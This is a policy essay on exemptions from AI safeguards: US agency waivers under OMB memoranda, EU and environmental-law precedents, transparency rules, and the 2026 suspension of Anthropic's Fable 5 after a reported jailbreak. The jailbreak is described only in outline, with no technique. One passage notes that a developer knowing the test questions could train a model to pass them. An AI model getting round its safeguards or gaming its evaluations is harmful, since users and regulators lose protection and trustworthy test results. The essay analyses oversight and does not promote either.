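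In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which kept the same basic design. The new memorandum created a single category of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. It kept the requirements for testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals, but dropped the duties to notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, to let them choose a human alternative. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to apply the safeguards to high-impact systems or safely stop using them.

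The change also gave slow agencies more time. Under M-24-10, an agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year for a particular use if it explained why it could not comply, how it was reducing the risks and how it would eventually meet the requirements. OMB promised not to renew extensions, so all of them would have ended by 1 December 2025. But OMB rescinded the memorandum before then, and the new deadline fell four months after that date. A system that missed the first deadline could therefore operate for 16 months without all the safeguards.

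### Four ways to avoid a safeguard

M-25-21 has no extensions, but it has three other ways to avoid a safeguard. The first is a waiver, which is almost unchanged from 2024. An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more safeguards for a specific system after a written risk assessment. The officer must find either that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground could apply to a safety mechanism that has to act instantly and could become more dangerous if a person had to approve each action. The second ground is much broader, because almost any safeguard impedes operations to some extent and the agency judges how much is acceptable.

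Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The officer must report it to OMB within 30 days, keep a central record, certify every year that it is still valid and reassess it if conditions change significantly. A waiver does not excuse the agency from other legal duties, such as the constitutional duty to give notice before taking away a benefit.

The second exemption frees a pilot of limited scale and duration from the safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out.

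The third is a determination that a system is not high-impact. M-25-21 lists uses presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can document why a particular system does not meet the definition. Under the 2024 rules, the chief AI officer had to make that decision personally, based on a risk assessment, and report it to OMB within 30 days. Now any "appropriate agency official" can make it and notify the chief AI officer, and OMB sees it only on request. Removing all the safeguards this way therefore requires less seniority than waiving one of them.

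The table compares these powers with the European ones.

| Power | Specific case? | Stated ground? | Substitute safeguard | Time limit | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46 permission | Yes | Yes, from a fixed list | Authority must find that the system meets the standard | Until the assessment is complete | Commission and other states |
| Article 46 urgent use | Yes | Yes | Results discarded if permission is refused | Request due without undue delay | National authority, after use begins |
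| Article 2(3) exclusion | No | No | None | None | None required |
| OMB extension (2024) | Yes | Yes | Plan to reduce risks | One year | OMB approval |
| US waiver | Yes | Yes | None required, but other safeguards remain | None, but yearly certification | OMB informed afterwards |
| US pilot (2025) | Yes | No | Safeguards where practicable | "Limited", with no figure | None required |
| Not high-impact (2025) | Yes | Yes | None | None | OMB on request |

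The 2024 extension was the best designed of the American powers because another office had to approve it and it had a fixed end date. A waiver, by contrast, can last indefinitely if the same officer keeps certifying it.

### What agencies reported

The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* reports that, as of 16 December 2024, agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, of which 227 affected rights or safety. OMB had granted extensions for 206 of those, or about nine in ten. It considered the agencies' reasons, their plans to limit the risks and whether switching off a system would interrupt critical services.

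That proportion may be too high. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a later total of about 2,133 uses for 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the share affecting rights or safety at roughly 16 percent, or about 340 uses. If OMB granted no further extensions, the existing ones covered about 60 percent of those 340.

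An agency that received an extension could also have some safeguards in place already. According to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*, agencies had by then completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. A system needed an extension whether it lacked one safeguard or all of them, and the total does not distinguish between these cases.

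The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, of which 445 are high-impact. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's data, counts 215 of these at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 114 at the Justice Department and 55 at the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of Health and Human Services, which reported the most uses, classed only two of its 447 as high-impact. Agencies determined that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they fell into categories that the memorandum presumes are high-impact.

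The high-impact share fell from about 16 percent to 12 percent, partly because NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, only one of which was high-impact. NASA's increase came mainly from listing research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 percent. The new definition may account for some of the remaining fall, so the drop does not prove that agencies were hiding risky systems.

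In the independent tally, agencies reported completed pre-deployment testing for only 45 of the 445 high-impact uses and an established appeal process for 16. They left about 70 percent of the answers about safeguards blank. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required these answers only for fully deployed systems, and many of the 445 were still in development or on trial, so a blank does not show that a safeguard was missing. The answers agencies did give are descriptions of their own systems and do not prove that the safeguards worked.

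The inventories also leave out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. They count each use once, however many people it affects, so a call-centre chatbot counts the same as a face-recognition app.

### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how agencies responded when the 365 days ran out. Its reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared some of the answers with the agencies' published inventories. The reporters could not inspect the systems, so this was not an audit, but they found several different responses to the deadline.

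Some agencies took systems out of use. Veterans Affairs reported safeguards for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and either retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, but did not say how many. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot, although a spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing.

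Other agencies reclassified their systems. The Energy Department decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system. These decisions may well be right. A general office assistant is not normally the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and OMB treats drafting documents and summarising reports as routine uses. But removing the label does not make a system safer, and only the agency's reasons would show which label was correct. When the Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory, FedScoop found that the department's border agency had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a justification.

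Several agencies were late. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact AI use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Transportation had not posted updates when FedScoop published its findings.

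Homeland Security's delay mattered because of Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and check their identity against a biometric database. FedScoop had reported earlier in the year that immigration officers were already using the app, although the agency had not finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential effects. The 365-day period allowed this. A shorter deadline for law enforcement systems would have reduced the time that people were exposed to an unassessed system.

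FedScoop found hardly any waivers. It described one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool apparently did not need a waiver.

So few waivers could mean that agencies were complying, or that they had not reported their waivers. Agencies may also have used their other powers instead. An agency that can run a system as a pilot or decide that it is not high-impact has little reason to request a waiver, which requires a senior official's written finding and a report to OMB. For the same reason, the inventories don't show how many systems the deadline stopped. About 9 percent of the uses listed in 2025 were retired, but agencies retire software for many reasons, including age and lack of use.

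### The case for flexibility and the objections

Agencies' best argument is that switching off a working system can hurt the people it serves. If software helps doctors find tumours in breast scans, a missing document is a poor reason to stop using it. Many commenters on the draft of M-24-10 also thought its original deadline of August 2024 was unrealistic, and OMB gave agencies four more months. These arguments justify an extension with a plan and an end date, but they are weaker reasons for a permanent waiver.

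The Trump administration argues that too much procedure keeps useful technology out of government. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseers of bureaucracy. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, complained that slow purchasing and security checks often leave agencies with outdated technology. These delays are a real problem, but an official responsible for promoting AI has a conflict of interest when also deciding which safeguards to waive.

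When the rules were still a draft in 2023, critics objected that chief AI officers would have too much discretion. They proposed reviewing waivers periodically, limiting their duration or abolishing them. OMB added a yearly certification and required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver, but did not set a time limit. Some agencies have set stricter rules. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

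More recent criticism concerns the definition of high-impact AI. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies had excluded systems because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That is easier to answer than whether the AI is the principal basis, because officials can almost always say that a person made the final decision. Friedler's test would also cover many trivial uses, which would make waivers more necessary. The 2024 memorandum also used the phrase "principal basis", so the problem predates the memorandum that replaced it.

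Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, points out that agencies have known about most of these safeguards since March 2024. This weakens the excuse for delay, even allowing for two government shutdowns. In April 2026, CDT (2026) described the first year of M-25-21 as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice", and blamed the agencies, unclear requirements and shrinking resources.

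The duty to stop using a non-compliant system is strict, but its enforcement depends on OMB. In 2023, commenters asked OMB to make agencies' budgets conditional on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to this when it replied in March 2024. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public. Somebody whom Mobile Fortify misidentifies cannot rely on the memorandum alone to make the government stop using the system, whereas environmental groups could ask a court to annul the Belgian law on the Doel reactors.

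## Disclosure and public participation

People cannot ask a court to examine an exemption they don't know about. A law on exemptions can require the authority that grants one to announce it, give its reasons, release whatever assessment replaced the usual review, and let people comment before it decides. The reasons help people judge whether to sue, and they can learn from the assessment what risks they face. Only the comment period gives them a chance to change the decision before it takes effect.

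### Exceptional cases and neighbouring countries

Article 2(4) of the EU's environmental directive, the exemption for exceptional cases, imposes all of these duties except the comment period. The government must give the public concerned its decision, its reasons and the results of any other assessment. If it concludes that no other assessment is suitable, it must still give its reasons. "The public concerned" means people who are likely to be affected by the project or have an interest in it, including recognised environmental groups.

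The exemption does not remove the duty to consult affected neighbouring countries. Even if Belgium had validly exempted the Doel reactors, people across the Dutch border could have commented on them. People in Antwerp would have had no such right under the directive, although national law can provide one.

The directive imposes none of the four duties when a government exempts a project that serves only defence or the response to a civil emergency, so the public may never learn of the exemption.

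### Reasons for not assessing a hospital

Officials can also skip an assessment by deciding that a project does not need one. The directive used to require them to publish this decision but did not mention reasons. In *Christopher Mellor v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2009), the European Court of Justice ruled that the decision itself did not have to include reasons, but that officials had to provide them if an interested party asked.

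In 2004 a company applied to build a secure hospital on a former naval base in Nidderdale, a protected landscape in northern England. The council at first decided that the hospital needed no assessment. Christopher Mellor, acting for local residents, then sent it information. In October 2006 the company's planning consultants learned that the council was changing its position and asked the Secretary of State to rule. Three days later, relying on Mellor's information and further advice, the council decided that the hospital did need an assessment. In December the Secretary of State overruled the council by letter, stating that the hospital was unlikely to have significant effects but not explaining why. British rules required officials to give full written reasons only when they demanded an assessment.

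The Court held that the decision itself need not contain reasons. But if an interested person asks, the authority must supply its reasons or the relevant information and documents, so that the person can judge whether a lawsuit is worthwhile. The reasons are sufficient if they make that judgement possible when combined with what the person already knows.

A right to reasons on request helps only people who already know about the decision. Under EU law, officials must now publish their main reasons for not requiring an assessment. The judgment remains useful where a law has no provision on reasons, because the Court relied on the general need to protect rights under EU law. Somebody affected by an exempt AI system could try the same argument, but would first have to show that they have a right under EU law.

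### The Aarhus Convention and old nuclear plants

The Aarhus Convention is a 1998 treaty on environmental information, public participation and access to the courts. The EU and most European countries have joined it. When an authority reconsiders or updates the operating conditions of a covered activity, Article 6(10) requires it to apply the usual participation rules, adapted as necessary and "where appropriate". Because the article concerns activities already in operation, it is the closest precedent for involving the public in the re-review of an AI system.

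*Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) summarises the findings of the committee that hears complaints under the treaty. In one case, Slovakia had issued the construction permit for two reactors at Mochovce in 1986, long before the treaty bound it. The committee held that the treaty could still apply to later decisions about the reactors, and that Slovakia should have involved the public when it updated their operating conditions. It also held that the treaty's words "where appropriate" do not leave the choice entirely to the government. A country is not answerable for failing to consult the public before it joined, so the treaty exempts old permits, though it can still cover new decisions about them.

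The committee treats a longer operating life as a change in operating conditions. It required public participation for a five-year extension at an Irish quarry and for one of more than two years at a chemical plant in Pontevedra, Spain. It then found that seven or eight more years at Spain's Almaraz nuclear plant could not be minimal, because the plant would produce more radioactive waste and there would be more time for an accident to happen. In a Dutch case, the committee found it inconceivable that a nuclear plant could run for 60 years instead of 40 without the potential for significant environmental effects. It would waive public participation only for an extension that lasts a minimal time and has obviously insignificant effects.

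Public participation can be necessary even if nobody proposes an extension. Czech authorities review the safety of the Dukovany nuclear plant every ten years. The committee held that the public must be able to take part in these reviews because they can change the plant's basic parameters. This applies even if the regulator changes nothing, or if its changes would make the plant safer.

According to the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee, the public's right to participate under Article 6(10) does not depend on whether a permit update needs an environmental assessment. This goes further than the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, under which renewing Brussels Airport's permit required no assessment because the renewal involved no physical works. Neighbours may therefore have a right to comment on a renewed permit even if no new assessment is required.

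The treaty does not cover AI models, but a legislator could borrow the committee's test. The public could then comment on a re-review that might lead a regulator to restrict or withdraw a model, but not on a check of a minor update. Consultation causes less delay for a released model than for a new one, because a released model can usually stay in use while people comment. The directive allows at least 30 days for comments on an assessment report, which is as long as the whole federal testing window for unreleased models. Users of a released model can also report their experience with it. If the regulator finds an immediate danger, it should restrict the model first and consult afterwards.

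### Registers and waivers

The EU AI Act creates a public database in which providers must register most high-risk systems before selling them. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control, which are among the hardest for people to avoid, go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. People affected by these systems therefore cannot look them up.

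The exemption for older systems also covers registration, which is one of the high-risk duties. A hiring tool that is exempt because its vendor first sold it in March 2027 therefore need not appear in the database. A rejected applicant who searches for the tool and finds nothing cannot tell whether it is exempt, unregistered in breach of the law, or not high-risk. A short entry giving the tool's name, its first date of sale and the ground for its exemption would take the vendor very little work.

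| Ground for skipping review | Announcement to the public | Reasons | Substitute assessment | Comment before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU environmental exemption, exceptional case | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there is one | Only in affected neighbouring countries |
| EU environmental exemption, defence or civil emergency | No | No | No | No |
| EU decision that a project needs no assessment | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | No |
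| Derogation under the EU AI Act | No, only to the Commission and member states | No | No | No |
| US agency waiver | Yes | In a summary | No | No |
| Frontier model older than the Californian or Illinois law | No | No | No | No |

The table shows the minimum that each law requires. The American rules are better than the AI Act on disclosure because they require agencies to publish a summary of each waiver, though not the written risk assessment behind it.

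### Transparency reports and what developers may black out

California and Illinois rely on reports that developers write about their own models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as a new model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. According to National Law Review (2026), a large developer that fails to publish a required report faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

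The reports required by the Californian law are due by the time a model is deployed, so the public may first read about its risks on the day it becomes available. This timing fits the law's purpose, which Ziosi describes as producing evidence for future policy, but it does not give anyone a say in the release.

The Illinois Act lets developers redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets and cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. California's rules are similar. Martinez, writing in the *American University Business Law Review*, notes that California's trade-secret provision covers only the developer's own secrets. A developer that has promised confidentiality to a supplier may not know how much it can redact.

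*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring a yearly audit from 2028. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

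Illinois will keep incident reports, summaries of the risks from internal use and the auditor's working papers entirely from the public by exempting them from its freedom-of-information law. The state itself is entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report, although the Act allows for the possibility that officials may sometimes hold the full version.

The FRONTIER bill would extend much of this nationally. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes published audit reports with redactions and a public registry of developers. The registry would at least let people see which companies to ask about older models.

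### The unpublished federal framework

The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models by early August 2026 and decided not to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. Outsiders know about the framework's exemptions only through leaks. For example, people told Politico that it would leave out lower-cost AI software.

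On 7 August, Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, requested the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. It sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's view that the executive branch is now choosing, without authority from any law, which companies can release their products. The group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks". Companies were already submitting models, and Congress might have had to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections for a related federal clearinghouse.

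The government refused on 30 October, twelve weeks after the request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld, which came to 60 pages:

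- the framework itself, seven pages long
- a seven-page draft executive order, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 46 pages of messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release

The government cited national security and a cybersecurity law to withhold the framework and the messages. It also claimed that the framework and the draft order were privileged, and that the messages contained confidential business information because the partners' names came from companies' customer lists. It said it could not separate out any part for release. By early November, no court appeared to have ruled on these claims.

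The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A newcomer cannot prepare for a test it is not allowed to read, or tell whether a rival's older model received an exemption that the newcomer could also have requested.

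The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) focuses more on the risk of political favouritism. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the present arrangement outsiders would have no reliable way to find out.

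### The objection from security and trade secrets

Some secrecy is necessary. A developer that knows the exact test questions can train a model to pass them, and a detailed account of how a model helped evaluators break into a network could help criminals do the same. Semafor's *View* adds that the framework's real use may be to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. An exemption notice can also be dangerous if it reveals to attackers which safeguard a system lacks.

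These are reasons to withhold particular details. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that the government might need to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works." Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* similarly argues that the definition of a covered model could be published safely. That definition seems unlikely to help an attacker, and a redacted summary could include it.

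Redaction works less well for trade secrets, because almost any valuable information that a company keeps private can qualify. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, gives the example of a new safety test that competitors could copy if they knew its basic premise. The developer could lawfully black out the whole procedure, and readers would not know how it had tested the model. Hattingh proposes barring developers from withholding trade secrets that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and letting the state contest redactions. The redaction clause Illinois enacted in 2026 includes neither proposal. An auditor will check compliance with it, but Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer will have the interest or expertise to argue about trade secrets.

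A state that waits to tighten these rules may find it harder to do so. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which Hattingh discusses, the US Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could be taking Monsanto's property if it disclosed pesticide data that the company had submitted under a promise of secrecy. Disclosing data submitted after the promise ended was not a taking. The ruling in effect grandfathered the older secrets. If states promise confidentiality in AI laws now, developers could claim the same protection for today's test results long after the rules change.

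Legislators can receive information that the public cannot. The Commission must report to the European Parliament every year on the use of Article 2(4), and from 2029 Illinois officials must send the legislature an annual report on safety incidents. But the Illinois report will contain only anonymous, combined figures, which cannot show whether a particular exemption was justified. To judge that, legislators would need to see the individual decisions, in confidence if necessary.

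Reviewers with security clearance or a duty of confidentiality could examine those decisions in full. The Illinois rules show how this might work, since they let a developer require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take copies. The remaining weakness is that the developer selects and pays the auditor. The companies that signed the White House accord are also hiring outside auditors, but the milestones that CNA lists do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

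Some information needs protection only for a while. The names of partners who tried a model early are sensitive before release and much less so once anyone can use it, although developers may still object to revealing their customers. A government could publish each exemption within a fixed period, such as six months, unless an official outside the testing programme agreed to extend the secrecy. If a developer will replace a model within a year, a much longer delay would mean that the public learned about the exemption only after the model was gone.

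### Whether comments change decisions

The Nidderdale case shows that comments can change a decision, but that the change may achieve little. Information from residents helped persuade the council to require an assessment, but a minister reversed the council's decision six weeks later.

Broader research on public participation is mildly encouraging. In 2008 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of environmental decisions when agencies do it well, but can make matters worse when they do it badly. In a 2006 study of American rulemaking, Jason and Susan Yackee found that agencies changed their rules to suit business commenters more than others. The effect of participation is hard to measure, because a developer who expects objections may change a plan before anyone comments, and an agency may make a change that its own experts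 had already recommended.

Consultation has no effect if officials have already made up their minds or do not read the replies. In a Dutch case that Schneider and Andrusevych summarise, an earlier political agreement on a target had left no realistic chance of rejecting it. Bulgarian authorities held six hearings on a change to a local plan and summed up the comments from all six in eight lines. The committee expects authorities to explain how they dealt with the comments. It has also found seven days too short for people to respond to a complex national plan. The Interior Department's ten-day comment period for energy projects would probably not satisfy the committee, though the United States has not joined the treaty.

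The best evidence on public participation in AI concerns general rules. Public comments on the 2023 draft rules for American agencies led to a later deadline for applying the safeguards and a yearly check on waivers. They did not narrow the exclusion for national security systems or otherwise change which systems the rules would cover.

None of the main AI laws gives the public a right to comment before a model is released or exempted, so there is hardly any evidence on public participation in decisions about individual models. From 2027, Illinois will let members of the public report serious incidents, but its officials must review only developers' reports and can choose whether to read the others.

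Public comments are probably more useful for some systems than others. Most people cannot judge whether a frontier model would help somebody build a biological weapon, so a regulator would learn more from outside specialists with access to the test results. But people whom software ranks or assesses, such as job applicants and benefit claimants, know things about it that its developer may not, such as which questions people misunderstand and which errors nobody corrects.

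## Frontier models already released

Evaluators who re-reviewed every frontier model in use would have little time left for new ones. A government therefore needs a reason to think that a model has become more dangerous since its release, or that its first tests missed something, before reviewing it again. Some released models meet that standard, but most probably don't.

### How a released model becomes more dangerous

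A released model can do more once its developer trains it further, or once users connect it to new tools or run several copies on one task for hours. If a model was tested in January, when it was only a chatbot, the results may not cover what people can do with it by September.

Safeguards also get weaker over time, because anyone who finds a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards) can share it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a few responses. It expected that people would eventually find universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. If that is right, passing a review at launch shows only that a model's safeguards are adequate for a limited time.

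Newer models also tend to have better safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts needed about 40 times as long to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse as for a model released six months earlier. Anthropic described the safeguards on Fable 5 as substantially more effective than those on any earlier model. Older models are therefore probably easier to misuse, although they can do less. If the developer still hosts an older model, it can add its current filters with little effort.

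### Why most older models matter less

Someone planning an attack would rather misuse the most capable model available. When Fable 5's filters block a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Anthropic model. This design makes sense only if the older model is less dangerous.

Open-weight models also catch up quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

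Based on these figures, a yearly re-review seems too slow. If a developer releases a model in January, open-weight models could match its hacking skills by August. If a regulator then withdrew the original model the following January, ordinary customers would lose access to it, while attackers could download one just as good at hacking.

Attackers can switch models less easily than the gap in benchmark scores suggests. A large open-weight model needs expensive hardware or a company willing to host it, and a careless or unskilled attacker may stick with a popular chatbot. The argument also applies only to misuse. If an older model makes dangerous mistakes in a hospital's software, the existence of a newer model elsewhere does not make it safer. Re-review for misuse is therefore most valuable in the first six months after release, while for malfunctions the model's age matters less than what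 people use it for.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The main federal policy on frontier models does not provide for re-review. President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

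The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, and they could include companies that run critical infrastructure. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

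The order measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. It is also written for models still under development. Unless the unpublished framework goes further than the order, developers have no reason to submit models they have already released, and all such models are in effect grandfathered. The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so it was already a legacy model when the framework was ready.

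### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a few trusted organisations doing defensive security work.

Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reconstructs what happened next from press reports. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials.

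The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

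The letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. According to the Miami Herald, it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models online.

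Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a new letter, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. These organisations in effect received a special-case exemption.

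Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

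Anthropic also made broader promises, including earlier government access to its models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It trained a new filter that, in more than 99 percent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

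David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's account on X. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Another official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none was as capable as Mythos.

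Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed no capability that other public models lacked. It later tested several less capable models, including its own older ones and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that they could produce the same results. It also reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these findings, but the government has not responded with results of its own. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said that the letter had not been reviewed by other departments and did not need to be.

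The government and Anthropic were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic was describing what the reported jailbreak had exposed, while officials were worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed more widely. The best argument for acting quickly is that a small gap in a very capable model's safeguards is more alarming than the same gap in a weak model's, because the model may have other gaps. But weeks of testing before release had not produced a universal jailbreak, and officials needed some evidence that this one could lead to something worse.

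### Doubts about the legal basis

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether export law covered the case. The regulation the Commerce Department cited concerns military-intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to nearly all foreign nationals. Users of a hosted model also receive only its answers, not its parameters or code, so it is unclear whether the developer has exported anything. The department could respond that foreign laboratories can train their own models on those answers. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

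The department often uses private letters of this kind for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. Rep. Liccardo's office published the questions as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

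The British MP Al Carns said that British hospitals and companies had been using Fable 5, and the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that another country can cut off. The Center for American Progress opposes the administration's secrecy but accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review.

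### Restricting a model without a set procedure

The case is good evidence for reviewing models after release. Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon found a way round them within days of the launch. The case also shows that a government can stop a hosted model within hours.

The government had no power designed for the purpose, so it used an export rule, which was much too broad. The rule sorts people by nationality, even though the danger came from a type of request. With a more suitable power, officials could have required Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model until it had fixed the problem, while hospitals and programmers kept using Fable 5 for everything else.

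If Anthropic's tests were right, the information that worried the government was available throughout June from models that stayed online. Either those models should have been restricted too, or the reported jailbreak was not enough to justify restricting Fable 5. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government could tell which, and this problem matters for every older model.

The order also affected other developers. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request on 26 June, and reportedly got permission for a general release on 8 July. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes OpenAI as saying that this should not become "the long-term default". Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary route. Lutnick wrote that officials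 had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with an executive order that disclaims any system of preclearance.

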